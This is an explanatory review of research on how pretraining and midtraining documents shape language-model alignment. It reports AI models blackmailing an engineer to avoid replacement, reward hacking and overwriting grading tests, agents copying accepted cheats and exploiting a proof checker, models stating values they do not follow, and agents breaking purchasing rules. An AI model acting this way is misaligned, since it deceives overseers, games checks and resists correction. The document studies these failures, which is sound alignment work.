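Here r_i is how strongly case i favours the first aim over the second. In most cases both aims call for the same answer, so r is 1 and the case teaches the model nothing about which to adopt. If pretraining made the good aim 1,000 times as likely as the other, 100,000 such cases would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1. But ten cases in which the judges wrongly rewarded flattery, each halving the odds, would reduce them to about 1 to 1. Real training doesn't calculate odds like this, but the example suggests why one side can be hopeful about what pretraining provides while the other worries about a few bad judgements.

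Evidence from humans doesn't settle this question. Most people keep their values as they become more capable, but they also spend their lives among others whose opinion matters to them. If Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, an adult still gets something like a caregiver's feedback thousands of times a day. Few people are free of this pressure and powerful enough to ignore everyone else, and their record isn't very reassuring about whether values last without it.

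Values may not need to generalize perfectly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can usually live and work together. The difference becomes dangerous mainly if one of them has great power or looks hard for loopholes.

Researchers can test how much a language model's starting odds matter by changing what it reads before giving it the same further training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can lead two models to adopt different values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect fades in less familiar situations and that more reinforcement learning outweighs it.

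## Does what a model reads before fine-tuning shape how it behaves afterwards?

Researchers can train several copies of a language model on nearly the same text, vary one kind of document, and give every copy the same post-training. If the copies still behave differently, the likely cause is the documents that varied. There is no equivalent experiment for childhood, because nobody can bring up the same child several times with different books.

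Most of these experiments use synthetic documents, such as stories, news articles and research papers, that another model wrote to resemble ordinary training text. The model being trained learns from them as it does from any pretraining text, without feedback on its own answers. The researchers hope to change the pretraining prior, the behaviour a model defaults to where later training gives no guidance.

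The documents in these experiments are mostly about AI. Web text contains a lot of science fiction about machines that deceive their makers, and a fair amount of research on how real ones might. A model that has learned from this text what AIs do, and then reads in its instructions that it is an AI, could behave the same way. The experiments therefore test only part of the comparison with childhood, namely whether a learner comes to behave like characters of its own kind. They don't change the much larger body of text about how people treat each other.

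### Four models and their reading

Tice and colleagues built four main versions of their small model. The first read ordinary web text. For the second, they used keywords to find documents about AI or sinister machines, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with other text. The third and fourth read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. The third model's documents showed AIs behaving badly in difficult situations, while the fourth's showed them behaving well and explained why the AIs had rejected the alternative.

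The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. The researchers gave every misaligned choice some appeal, such as gaining more power or avoiding a shutdown. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents to match each of 2,671 questions, and none for the other 1,503.

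The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives this rate after post-training, on the questions with matching documents, when the model was also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Matching documents | No matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
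| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Before post-training, the good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions that no document had covered. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. This may be because the web already contains so many examples of AIs behaving badly that a few more make little difference, whereas examples of AIs resisting temptation are rare.

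Removing the text about AI lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary web text pushes models towards the worse choice. Part of the 45% could still reflect confusion, since a model guessing between two options would be misaligned half the time.

The questions without matching documents also test generalization less than they seem to. They came from a textbook on AI safety and covered similar dangers, such as deception and the pursuit of power, in the same two-choice format. Tice and colleagues also tried documents that were further from the test, rewriting old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind and loyal AI. Models that read these improved far less than models that read about AIs in high-stakes situations. The researchers suggest that this is because novels are mostly plot and scenery, or because a model this small can't generalize from a friendly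 companion to the ethics of designing a successor. Children who heard about beavers dividing wood had similar trouble applying the lesson to stickers.

### What was left after post-training

All the models went through the same post-training, and it didn't erase the difference between them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read the good examples. On the questions without matching documents, the figures were 31% and 7%.

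Without that instruction, the second model got slightly worse in post-training, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly taught refusals and so gave little guidance on a test about deceiving people and seeking power. One would expect the pretraining prior to matter most where post-training gives little guidance, so more relevant post-training might have left a smaller gap.

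A model can evidently get a low score without being trained on these documents. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size whose training included none of them, chose the misaligned action about 8% of the time when given the same instruction.

The 21% is the most surprising figure in the table, because the model that had read extra bad examples behaved better after post-training than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues point to earlier research in which models that saw more toxic text in pretraining were easier to make polite afterwards. A model that has read many examples of misbehaviour may form a clearer internal concept of it, which post-training can then use to steer the model away from misbehaving, as Millidge's account of human values would suggest.

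However, the benefit appeared only when the bad examples were spread throughout pretraining. When the researchers added them only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, the finished models chose the misaligned action 42% or 43% of the time, which is worse than with no extra documents. This may be because of the timing, or because these models read only about a tenth as many of the documents. The researchers also can't explain why the model that read them throughout started to improve early in midtraining, before any post-training, while it was still reading bad examples at the same rate. They trained each version only once, so some of these results could be due to chance.

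Pretraining on more bad behaviour might make a model easier to corrupt as well as easier to correct. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of "misaligned" data in the pretraining of a small artificial model, then trained it to misbehave on a single task. When that task was hard to learn, the misbehaviour spread further to other tasks in models pretrained on more bad data. The change in other tasks, as a fraction of the change in the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The data weren't natural language, and repeating the experiment with large language models would be extremely expensive.

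### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested the documents from Tice's team on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason, using example solutions and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar questions. They left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

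On the two-choice questions, the model that had read good examples did best and the one that had read bad examples did worst, as expected. But the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The researchers then ran seven tests in which the models had to write their own answers. One used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that tended to elicit deception. In another, the model could blackmail somebody who was about to replace it. On five of them, it made little difference whether a model had read about good AIs or bad ones. The model that had read good examples did better on blackmail, but the one that had read bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model that had read neither. Perhaps reading anything about AI misbehaviour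 makes the subject more salient to a model, whether the AIs in the text behave well or badly.

In the last set of tests, the models worked as agents. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three models didn't differ significantly across these tests. Except on the two-choice questions, the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents.

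The two teams' results agree in direction on the one test they both used, even though this looks like a failure to replicate. Tice and colleagues' models weren't capable enough for realistic agent tests, so they didn't run any. Their well-behaved model might have shown no advantage on those tests either.

Several differences might still explain why the effect was so much weaker at OpenAI:

- The models there read far fewer of the documents, 340 million tokens compared with about 5.5 billion. But some of Tice's models read only 500 million, late in training, and kept a clear advantage after post-training, so the amount is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
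- The documents came after pretraining, and earlier reading may last longer.
- The larger model was better behaved to begin with, which left less to improve.
- It went through reinforcement learning on tasks, which Tice's models did not. Byrnes would expect this to weaken whatever a model had picked up by imitation.
- It had no safety training, so nothing in its later training connected the well-behaved AIs in the documents with the assistant it was becoming.

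Korbak and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that models that have read about AI safety are simply better at noticing when someone is testing them. If so, some of the apparent benefit of the good examples would disappear in real use.

### Stories and a constitution

Two months later, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published much more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The paper tries to explain why the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It attributes the behaviour to a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and included hardly any cases in which the model acted by itself with software tools. In such cases, a Claude 4 model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in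 those stories.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved substantially more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is a hint that the effect of its safety training depended partly on the name.

To change the prior, the researchers generated stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then gave it the same brief training in conversation as a model that had not read them. The model that had read the stories misbehaved less in the test scenarios. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

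Some of the stories described the AI's state of mind as well as its actions. In these, an AI might set boundaries with a difficult user, or make a mistake without dwelling on it. Adding 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

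Fiction helped here, although it had done little for Tice's models. The Claude models were much more capable and may have been better at drawing a lesson from a story. Their stories were also written to illustrate a particular set of principles. Nobody has given both sets of stories to the same model to test which of these differences mattered.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so training on the documents evidently did more than help them recite it. But although the models had learned what Claude was supposed to value, they hadn't fully taken it as a description of themselves. They gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", as did Claude Opus 4.5, a later commercial model.

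The benefit of the documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the two teams rewarded different things. Anthropic's researchers rewarded the model for being harmless, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers to mathematics and code questions, which the documents had no bearing on. A benefit is more likely to last when the rewards reinforce it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

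### Reasons and bare examples

The same researchers also compared different kinds of example conversation. Although this comparison concerns fine-tuning, it helps explain what a model might get from documents but not from examples.

They began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI could have done something unethical, in situations much like those in the test, but didn't. Training on these reduced misbehaviour in the test only from 22% to 15%. For a second version, they had prompted the AI to think about its ethical obligations, so it explained why it chose not to. Training on this version, which differed from the first mainly in the reasons the AI gave, reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

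An example without a reason can teach many different lessons. A model that sees an AI ignore some compromising emails might learn not to blackmail people, or only to get on with its work and leave old emails alone. Explaining why the AI ignored them rules out the second lesson. A boy gets the same advantage from overhearing why his mother thinks her colleague behaved badly.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on conversations that looked much less like the test. In these, a *user* faced an ethical problem and asked the AI for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind with reasons, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour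 rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Li and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on documents about a "model spec", a description of how a model should behave. They compared a spec of five basic rules with two expanded versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed subrules. Both additions made models behave better in unfamiliar situations. The explanations were better than the subrules at preventing models from twisting their own safety rules to justify doing harm. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

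### One set of examples, two lessons

The cleanest demonstration that earlier reading can steer later learning comes from Li and colleagues. They took two copies of a small open model and trained each on documents about a different spec. Both specs called for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those tastes.

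When the researchers asked about other subjects, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second tended to express pro-American political opinions. Nothing in the conversations favoured either lesson. Similarly, if two children watch the same father give away a toy, one could conclude that people should share and the other that the toy was broken, depending on what they had heard about him before.

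Li and colleagues then turned to scenarios in which an AI agent discovers that its company may replace it and can do harm to prevent this. They used a spec that explained, partly with ideas from Buddhism, why an AI needn't fear being replaced. Reading about the spec and then learning from suitable conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone came close to this. A model that had read about the spec could also reach the same result with 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations than one that hadn't.

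That advantage may not last with longer training. In one of the models, training on enough conversations with written reasoning brought misbehaviour close to zero even without the documents. A company with many good examples might therefore gain little from the documents, at least in situations the examples cover.

A more basic objection to relying on documents about well-behaved AIs is that good behaviour in a story is compatible both with an AI that means well and with one that is waiting for a better opportunity. Reading the story may therefore not make either character more probable relative to the other, which would be a case where r is 1 in the calculation about flattery. Writers can partly address this by describing the AI's thoughts, or by showing it pass up many chances to misbehave over many years. But a model cannot verify the author's account of what the character is thinking,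 and a very patient schemer would also fit most of these stories.

### A handful of examples to the contrary

The conversations in the cheese experiment were perfectly ambiguous, but real training data rarely are. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a few fine-tuning examples conflict with what the model read earlier.

In one experiment, a model assigns ships to trade routes in an invented world. It can follow a charter of rules about fair treatment or pick the cheapest crew. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two policies led to the same choice. Afterwards, when the policies conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second group chose profit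 92% of the time. So far, this agrees with the result about cheese.

The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the opposite policy. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. Those 164 examples were enough to reverse the effect of the 190 million tokens of documents it had read. The model that had read about profit fell from 92% to 46%.

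The earlier calculation about odds gives an idea of how little each example had to do. Following the charter 90% of the time means odds of 9 to 1, and 13% means odds of about 0.15 to 1. If all 164 examples had equal effect, each would have multiplied the odds by

r = (0.15 ÷ 9)^(1/164) ≈ 0.975

Each example therefore needed to shift the odds by only 2.5%. The other 8,028 examples couldn't counteract this because they fitted both policies equally well. A few misjudged rewards could undo what a model learned in pretraining in the same way, which is what people who worry about flattery fear.

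When asked about the charter in conversation, the model still described the rules correctly and claimed to prefer following them to making a profit, about as often as the model that actually followed them. An audit consisting only of questions about its values would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even without contrary examples. Reading about the charter made a different model follow it 34 percentage points more often when the model then learned from ambiguous examples, but only 8 points more often when it learned the same task from rewards without writing out any reasoning. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

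Baines and colleagues also tested whether models apply rules that they have only read about. The charter had seven clauses, and the later examples demonstrated five of them. The largest model, with about 110 billion weights, followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These rates fell when the researchers removed examples of the two clauses in action from the documents, leaving only descriptions. Reading about a rule helped, but models learned it much more reliably from examples of somebody following it. In the experiments on generosity, what adults did likewise influenced children more than what they preached.

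The researchers warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies, which publish few details. Their invented world also has no counterpart in ordinary text. A norm like honesty, which appears in millions of training documents, might be harder to change than a charter for trading ships.

### Effects that fade and come back

An effect that disappears in post-training may persist in some form. Anthropic's earliest experiment on this subject, from January 2025, was about reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents saying either that Claude often does this or that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

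In one model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after it read documents saying that Claude cheats, and fell to 2.9% after it read documents saying that Claude doesn't. The documents saying that Claude cheats also raised the rate of attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, from 0.02% to 0.09%. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, including these attempts. Milder effects, such as telling users what they wanted to hear about politics, sometimes remained but were much weaker.

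Hu and colleagues then gave some models post-training that left them with very little interest in rewards, and placed them in an environment that rewarded hacking. All of them began to hack more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about rewards much more than the others. The reading had made no visible difference until the models entered that environment. This pattern resembles Bandura's distinction between acquiring a behaviour and performing it.

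The documents about an honest Claude also had a side effect. Some argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn a high reward. One of the larger models trained on them hacked less but reasoned about rewards more often, in 2.2% of its answers instead of 0.5%. This mistake resembles that of the kindergarteners who watched an episode about tolerance and came away thinking about dogs.

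Researchers have had less success using documents to protect models against the effects of later training. A model that learns one narrow kind of misconduct, such as reward hacking, sometimes misbehaves in unrelated ways too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent this with synthetic documents. Models trained on them scored worse than the baseline, and diluting the documents to 1% of the text didn't help. Tice and colleagues had also found that their good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

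One explanation is that models don't always believe what they read. According to Anthropic's summary of its research in *Believe It or Not*, training on synthetic documents only sometimes implants genuine beliefs.

### Values from the first token

In nearly all these experiments, the model had already processed most of its training text before it was trained on the documents meant to shape its character. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to childhood, in which comments on right and wrong come from the start. Roland Aydin, a co-author, had argued for "raising" models instead of training them.

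Researchers inserted a short first-person comment into about a tenth of the documents in an ordinary pretraining set. The comments averaged 53 tokens and reflected on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. A model trained on this text learned to predict both the documents and what a decent observer would think of them. It was then post-trained on conversations in which the assistant spoke in that observer's voice.

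For comparison, another model got the same comments only at the end of pretraining. Both had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers gave them moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers that somebody faked the trial results for a life-saving drug, and it must either report the fraud or hide it to keep the drug available. The model that read the comments from the beginning chose the risky or deceptive option less often, and ranked truthfulness and justice above other values. The model that read them late did no better on these dilemmas than one that never read them.

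The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model with less training and 19 points in the larger one. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, experiments that add documents to a finished base model will have underestimated what reading can do. But comments added late worked at least as well as early ones at making the model resist users who tried to trick it into helping with something harmful.

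Much of the benefit of the early start was lost when the researchers used ordinary answers in post-training instead of answers in the observer's voice. Minder and colleagues argue that this happened because post-training has to attach the assistant to a persona the model already knows. On that view, the model at OpenAI may have learned about well-behaved AIs without learning to identify itself as one.

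Tice and colleagues had found a much smaller advantage for early documents. With no special instruction, their models chose the misaligned action 13% of the time when the good examples ran through all of pretraining and 15% when they came in a short stage at the end. But their test questions were similar to the documents, and late reading may be enough for such a test. The comments may also have worked better because they were attached to ordinary text about people, so the model practised moral judgement on a much wider range of subjects.

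Anthropic's view has become more cautious since the results on blackmail. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gives no figures for this judgement, which appears in a statement of research plans, but Lindsey's team investigates the company's models when they misbehave. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

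Late timing might be part of the reason, if the results with small models hold for large ones. To find out, a company would have to pretrain a large model at least twice, with and without the early comments. Even the small models that Tice and colleagues trained each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an expensive chip that AI companies use.

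## Do language models copy conduct they have seen accepted?

Researchers can test whether a finished model copies other agents by showing it what they have done, which costs little compared with pretraining a large model twice. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind with 20,111 AI agents. Some of the experiments kept a teammate's cheat the same and changed only its label, much as Bandura had changed only the ending of a film.

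### A test that honest code can't pass

Each agent got a programming problem and tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them, and said to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass therefore counted as cheating, while an honest agent could submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

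Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had handed in. In most experiments, a program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it rejected honest work and accepted successful cheats.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the higher rate to a line in the team instructions saying that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who later saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

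The last comparison may exaggerate the effect of the example, because a team that already had a cheat in its record may have had a problem that was easy to cheat on. Vaid also planted records, which avoids this difficulty. Adding one accepted cheat to a planted record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra.

### Permission or a method?

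Agents might copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission. They might also copy it because they have no other way to pass the faulty test and they can see in the record that the cheat works. The table combines results for gpt-5.6-luna from three experiments. The "acceptance rule" is the sentence about code that passes the visible tests.

| What the agents saw | How many cheated |
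|---|---|
| No cheat and no acceptance rule | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance rule only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, without labels or the rule | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat with its label, without the rule | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat and the rule, without labels | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat, its label and the rule | 81 of 84 (96%) |

We can compare the odds of cheating in the first three rows:

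acceptance rule alone: (30 ÷ 38) ÷ (4 ÷ 64) ≈ 13

cheat alone: (54 ÷ 30) ÷ (4 ÷ 64) ≈ 29

Permission and example both matter. The acceptance rule multiplied the odds by about 13 without showing anybody how to cheat, and the example of cheating multiplied them by about 29 without any sign of approval. The example probably matters more, but these figures are rough because the agents came from different experiments.

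An unlabelled cheat shows an agent how to cheat, and also that a teammate was willing to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid presented the same accepted cheat to some agents as their own earlier attempt. Of these 84 agents, 72 cheated, compared with all 84 of those who saw it as a teammate's work. The teammate's example therefore made some difference, but most agents cheated without it.

The labels seem to test the effect of permission more cleanly, because they leave the method unchanged. Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labelled "accepted" than the same cheat when it was labelled "rejected", had no label, or carried a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But "rejected" could also suggest that the code doesn't work, which would deter an agent that was only looking for a working method.

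The audit largely avoids this problem. According to the note, the audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, which doesn't suggest that the code had failed the tests. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, which is good evidence that some agents had been relying on permission, though the remaining copying suggests that many didn't need it.

Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code before labelling it. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

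Some agents may have misunderstood the project's requirements. When Vaid added a note that the test was known to be faulty, cheating by gpt-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, even though the cheat was still there and labelled as accepted. Without the note, these agents may have taken the acceptance as evidence that the test was right. The same note reduced cheating by gpt-5.6-luna only from 95% to 81%, so such a misunderstanding can't explain most of that model's cheating.

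The agents' written reasoning often mentioned that the conduct had been accepted, but Vaid puts more weight on the experiments with labels, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

### When somebody objects

Honest agents could reduce cheating by posting a team chat warning that named the faulty test and the rule. When the cheat had no label, one warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment with unlabelled records and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

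Warnings helped much less when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. A parent's warning might similarly have less effect on a child who has just watched another adult allow the forbidden behaviour.

Cheating could also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

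A Google DeepMind case study shows something similar in a less controlled setting. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, and the system added every accepted proof to a shared library. The agents had proved 37 when one found a flaw in the automatic checker. Others learned from the library how to exploit it, and within half an hour the agents had used the flaw to get proofs of the remaining 34 accepted.

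Nine of the agents cheated without hesitation, and five more did so after first refusing. Another 24 reported the cheating, warned others or protested in some other way, although nobody had asked them to. The other 62 never noticed. So of the 38 agents who noticed, 14 cheated and 24 objected, which is a much better record than that of Vaid's agents. (The first of Bandura's four processes, attention, evidently matters for AI agents too.)

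The five agents who changed their minds most resemble children who see an offence go unpunished. They had been told that cheaters would face rejection and get no credit, but one of them concluded from its peers' success that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". They also had a reason to hurry, because only the first agent to solve a problem got credit for it. The agents who objected had learned of the cheating from the same library. Hiding everyone's work might have slowed the copying, but it would also have made the cheating harder to detect.

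### Some models don't copy

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. It was the only Anthropic model that Vaid tested, so its behavior could come from the company's training or from something particular to that model. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026), an engineer, describes an informal check of smaller Claude models, with an old, approved cheat left in the code. The models did not copy it in any of the 80 runs.

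Another experiment produced a different ranking. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they cheated, then showed their code to 14 other models. (This Hu is not the one whose team trained models on documents about reward hacking.) After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat 85% of the time, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and could revise its code, it cheated in about a quarter of cases. A single test is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendency to copy.

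Hu and colleagues also point out that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't work out how to use it. This can't explain the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which understood the problem well enough to report it every time.

### What happened to the others?

A purchasing experiment separates outcomes from methods more completely, because a model can buy from the cheaper supplier without being shown how. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

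Some models rarely complied with the regulation when the fine was small and an audit unlikely. But when told that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 92% of the time, up from 8%, and Gemini 3 Flash did so 80% of the time, up from 12%. News that another company had escaped an audit had less effect, significantly lowering compliance in only two of the twelve models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok.

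News of a punished peer could make a fine seem more likely, but that alone would not deter a model that compared only the sums of money. The small fine was $2,400, exactly the difference between the two prices, so such a model would have broken the rule even if it thought the chance of a fine was 99%. The model may also have inferred from the news that the authorities took the regulation seriously, or that breaking it would have other consequences, such as bad publicity. Each result comes from at most 25 answers, but changes of 68 and 84 points are far too large to be due to chance.

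### How close is this to the Bobo doll?

Vaid's agents, like Bandura's children, copied the same conduct less when it had a worse outcome. In both cases, observers could still copy what they had seen despite the bad outcome.

The difference is that so many of Vaid's agents went ahead anyway. Bandura's children had no particular reason to hit the doll until he offered them stickers and juice, whereas Vaid's agents had a task to complete and no honest way to pass all the tests. Their situation may have been more like the second part of Bandura's experiment, when the offer of a reward removed the effect of the film's ending. If so, we shouldn't expect a "rejected" label to restrain them much.

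Vaid's experiments also provide less evidence about acquisition. A few agents cheated without seeing an example, so the model could already cheat in some ways. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so it can't have learned the cheat only by copying the text. Vaid's agents also all had written instructions not to cheat, unlike the children in the doll experiment, who were given no rule against hitting the doll. In that respect the agents were more like the children who heard an adult preach charity and then watched the adult keep the winnings.

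### What remains when the record is gone

The main limit on the analogy is that Vaid's agents learned nothing lasting. A model chooses its output from probabilities of the form

p(next token | instructions, task, record; W)

where W stands for the model's weights. Reading a teammate's code adds to the text on which the prediction depends, but leaves W unchanged. Pretraining changes W itself, so its effects can last after the text is gone.

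Vaid moved agents on to a new problem with an empty record. When the conversation continued, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But the earlier cheat was still in the conversation, so the model could draw on it. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared, with rates of 39% and 32%.

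A boy who watches his sister get away with grabbing a truck can still remember it at another playgroup the following week. In the research on generosity, what children had seen still affected them two months later. Vaid's result may more closely resemble the behavior of adults who break a rule because they see signs that others have broken it, then behave normally elsewhere.

Copying can still outlast the agent that started it if the cheat stays in shared files. Hu and colleagues worked out when this happens. Suppose that a small fraction x of the accepted code consists of cheats, and that each new agent sees k pieces of it. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. If an agent that sees one cheats with probability θ, and agents that see none solve the task honestly with probability u, the fraction of cheats in the next round is about

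R × x, where R = kθ ÷ u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an easy task with u = 0.9 gives R ≈ 0.56, while a hard one with u = 0.2 gives R = 2.5, because hard tasks have fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating became more common after the original cheater had left, and the agents justified it more often and more persuasively in their code comments. The model's weights hadn't changed, but the group's files now contained something like a bad custom and excuses for it.

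### Learning about rewards in training

Even a few training examples can have lasting effects. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model later gave such advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and never with polite ones. In other experiments, a model took on the habits of helpful characters about 50% of the time and those of dismissive characters about 10% of the time. This resembles children's selective copying, though copying here seems to depend on a character's similarity to the assistant rather than on affection or admiration. The experiments varied which characters showed a behavior but did not vary whether the behavior was rewarded.

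In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on opposing sets of documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other described the reverse. The models then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

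A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So more direct feedback seems to have made the model more responsive to what it read about rewards. Similarly, the Omaha kindergarteners copied a man on television more when they had just been rewarded for matching somebody else.

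But Højmark and colleagues left out descriptions of AIs acting on these preferences, because a model might have imitated the behavior. Tice and colleagues instead varied how the AIs in their documents behaved. A search of recent preprints turned up no experiment that trained models on documents showing the same conduct and varied only whether it was rewarded or punished. So it isn't clear whether pretraining has an effect like the one Bandura found.

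Vaid's results can't fill this gap, because permission can work differently during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that asking a model to misbehave while training it on bad examples leaves it better behaved afterwards, when prompts no longer ask for misconduct. That method concerns answers the model itself learns to give, but it shows that permission can encourage misconduct in the moment without making it last.
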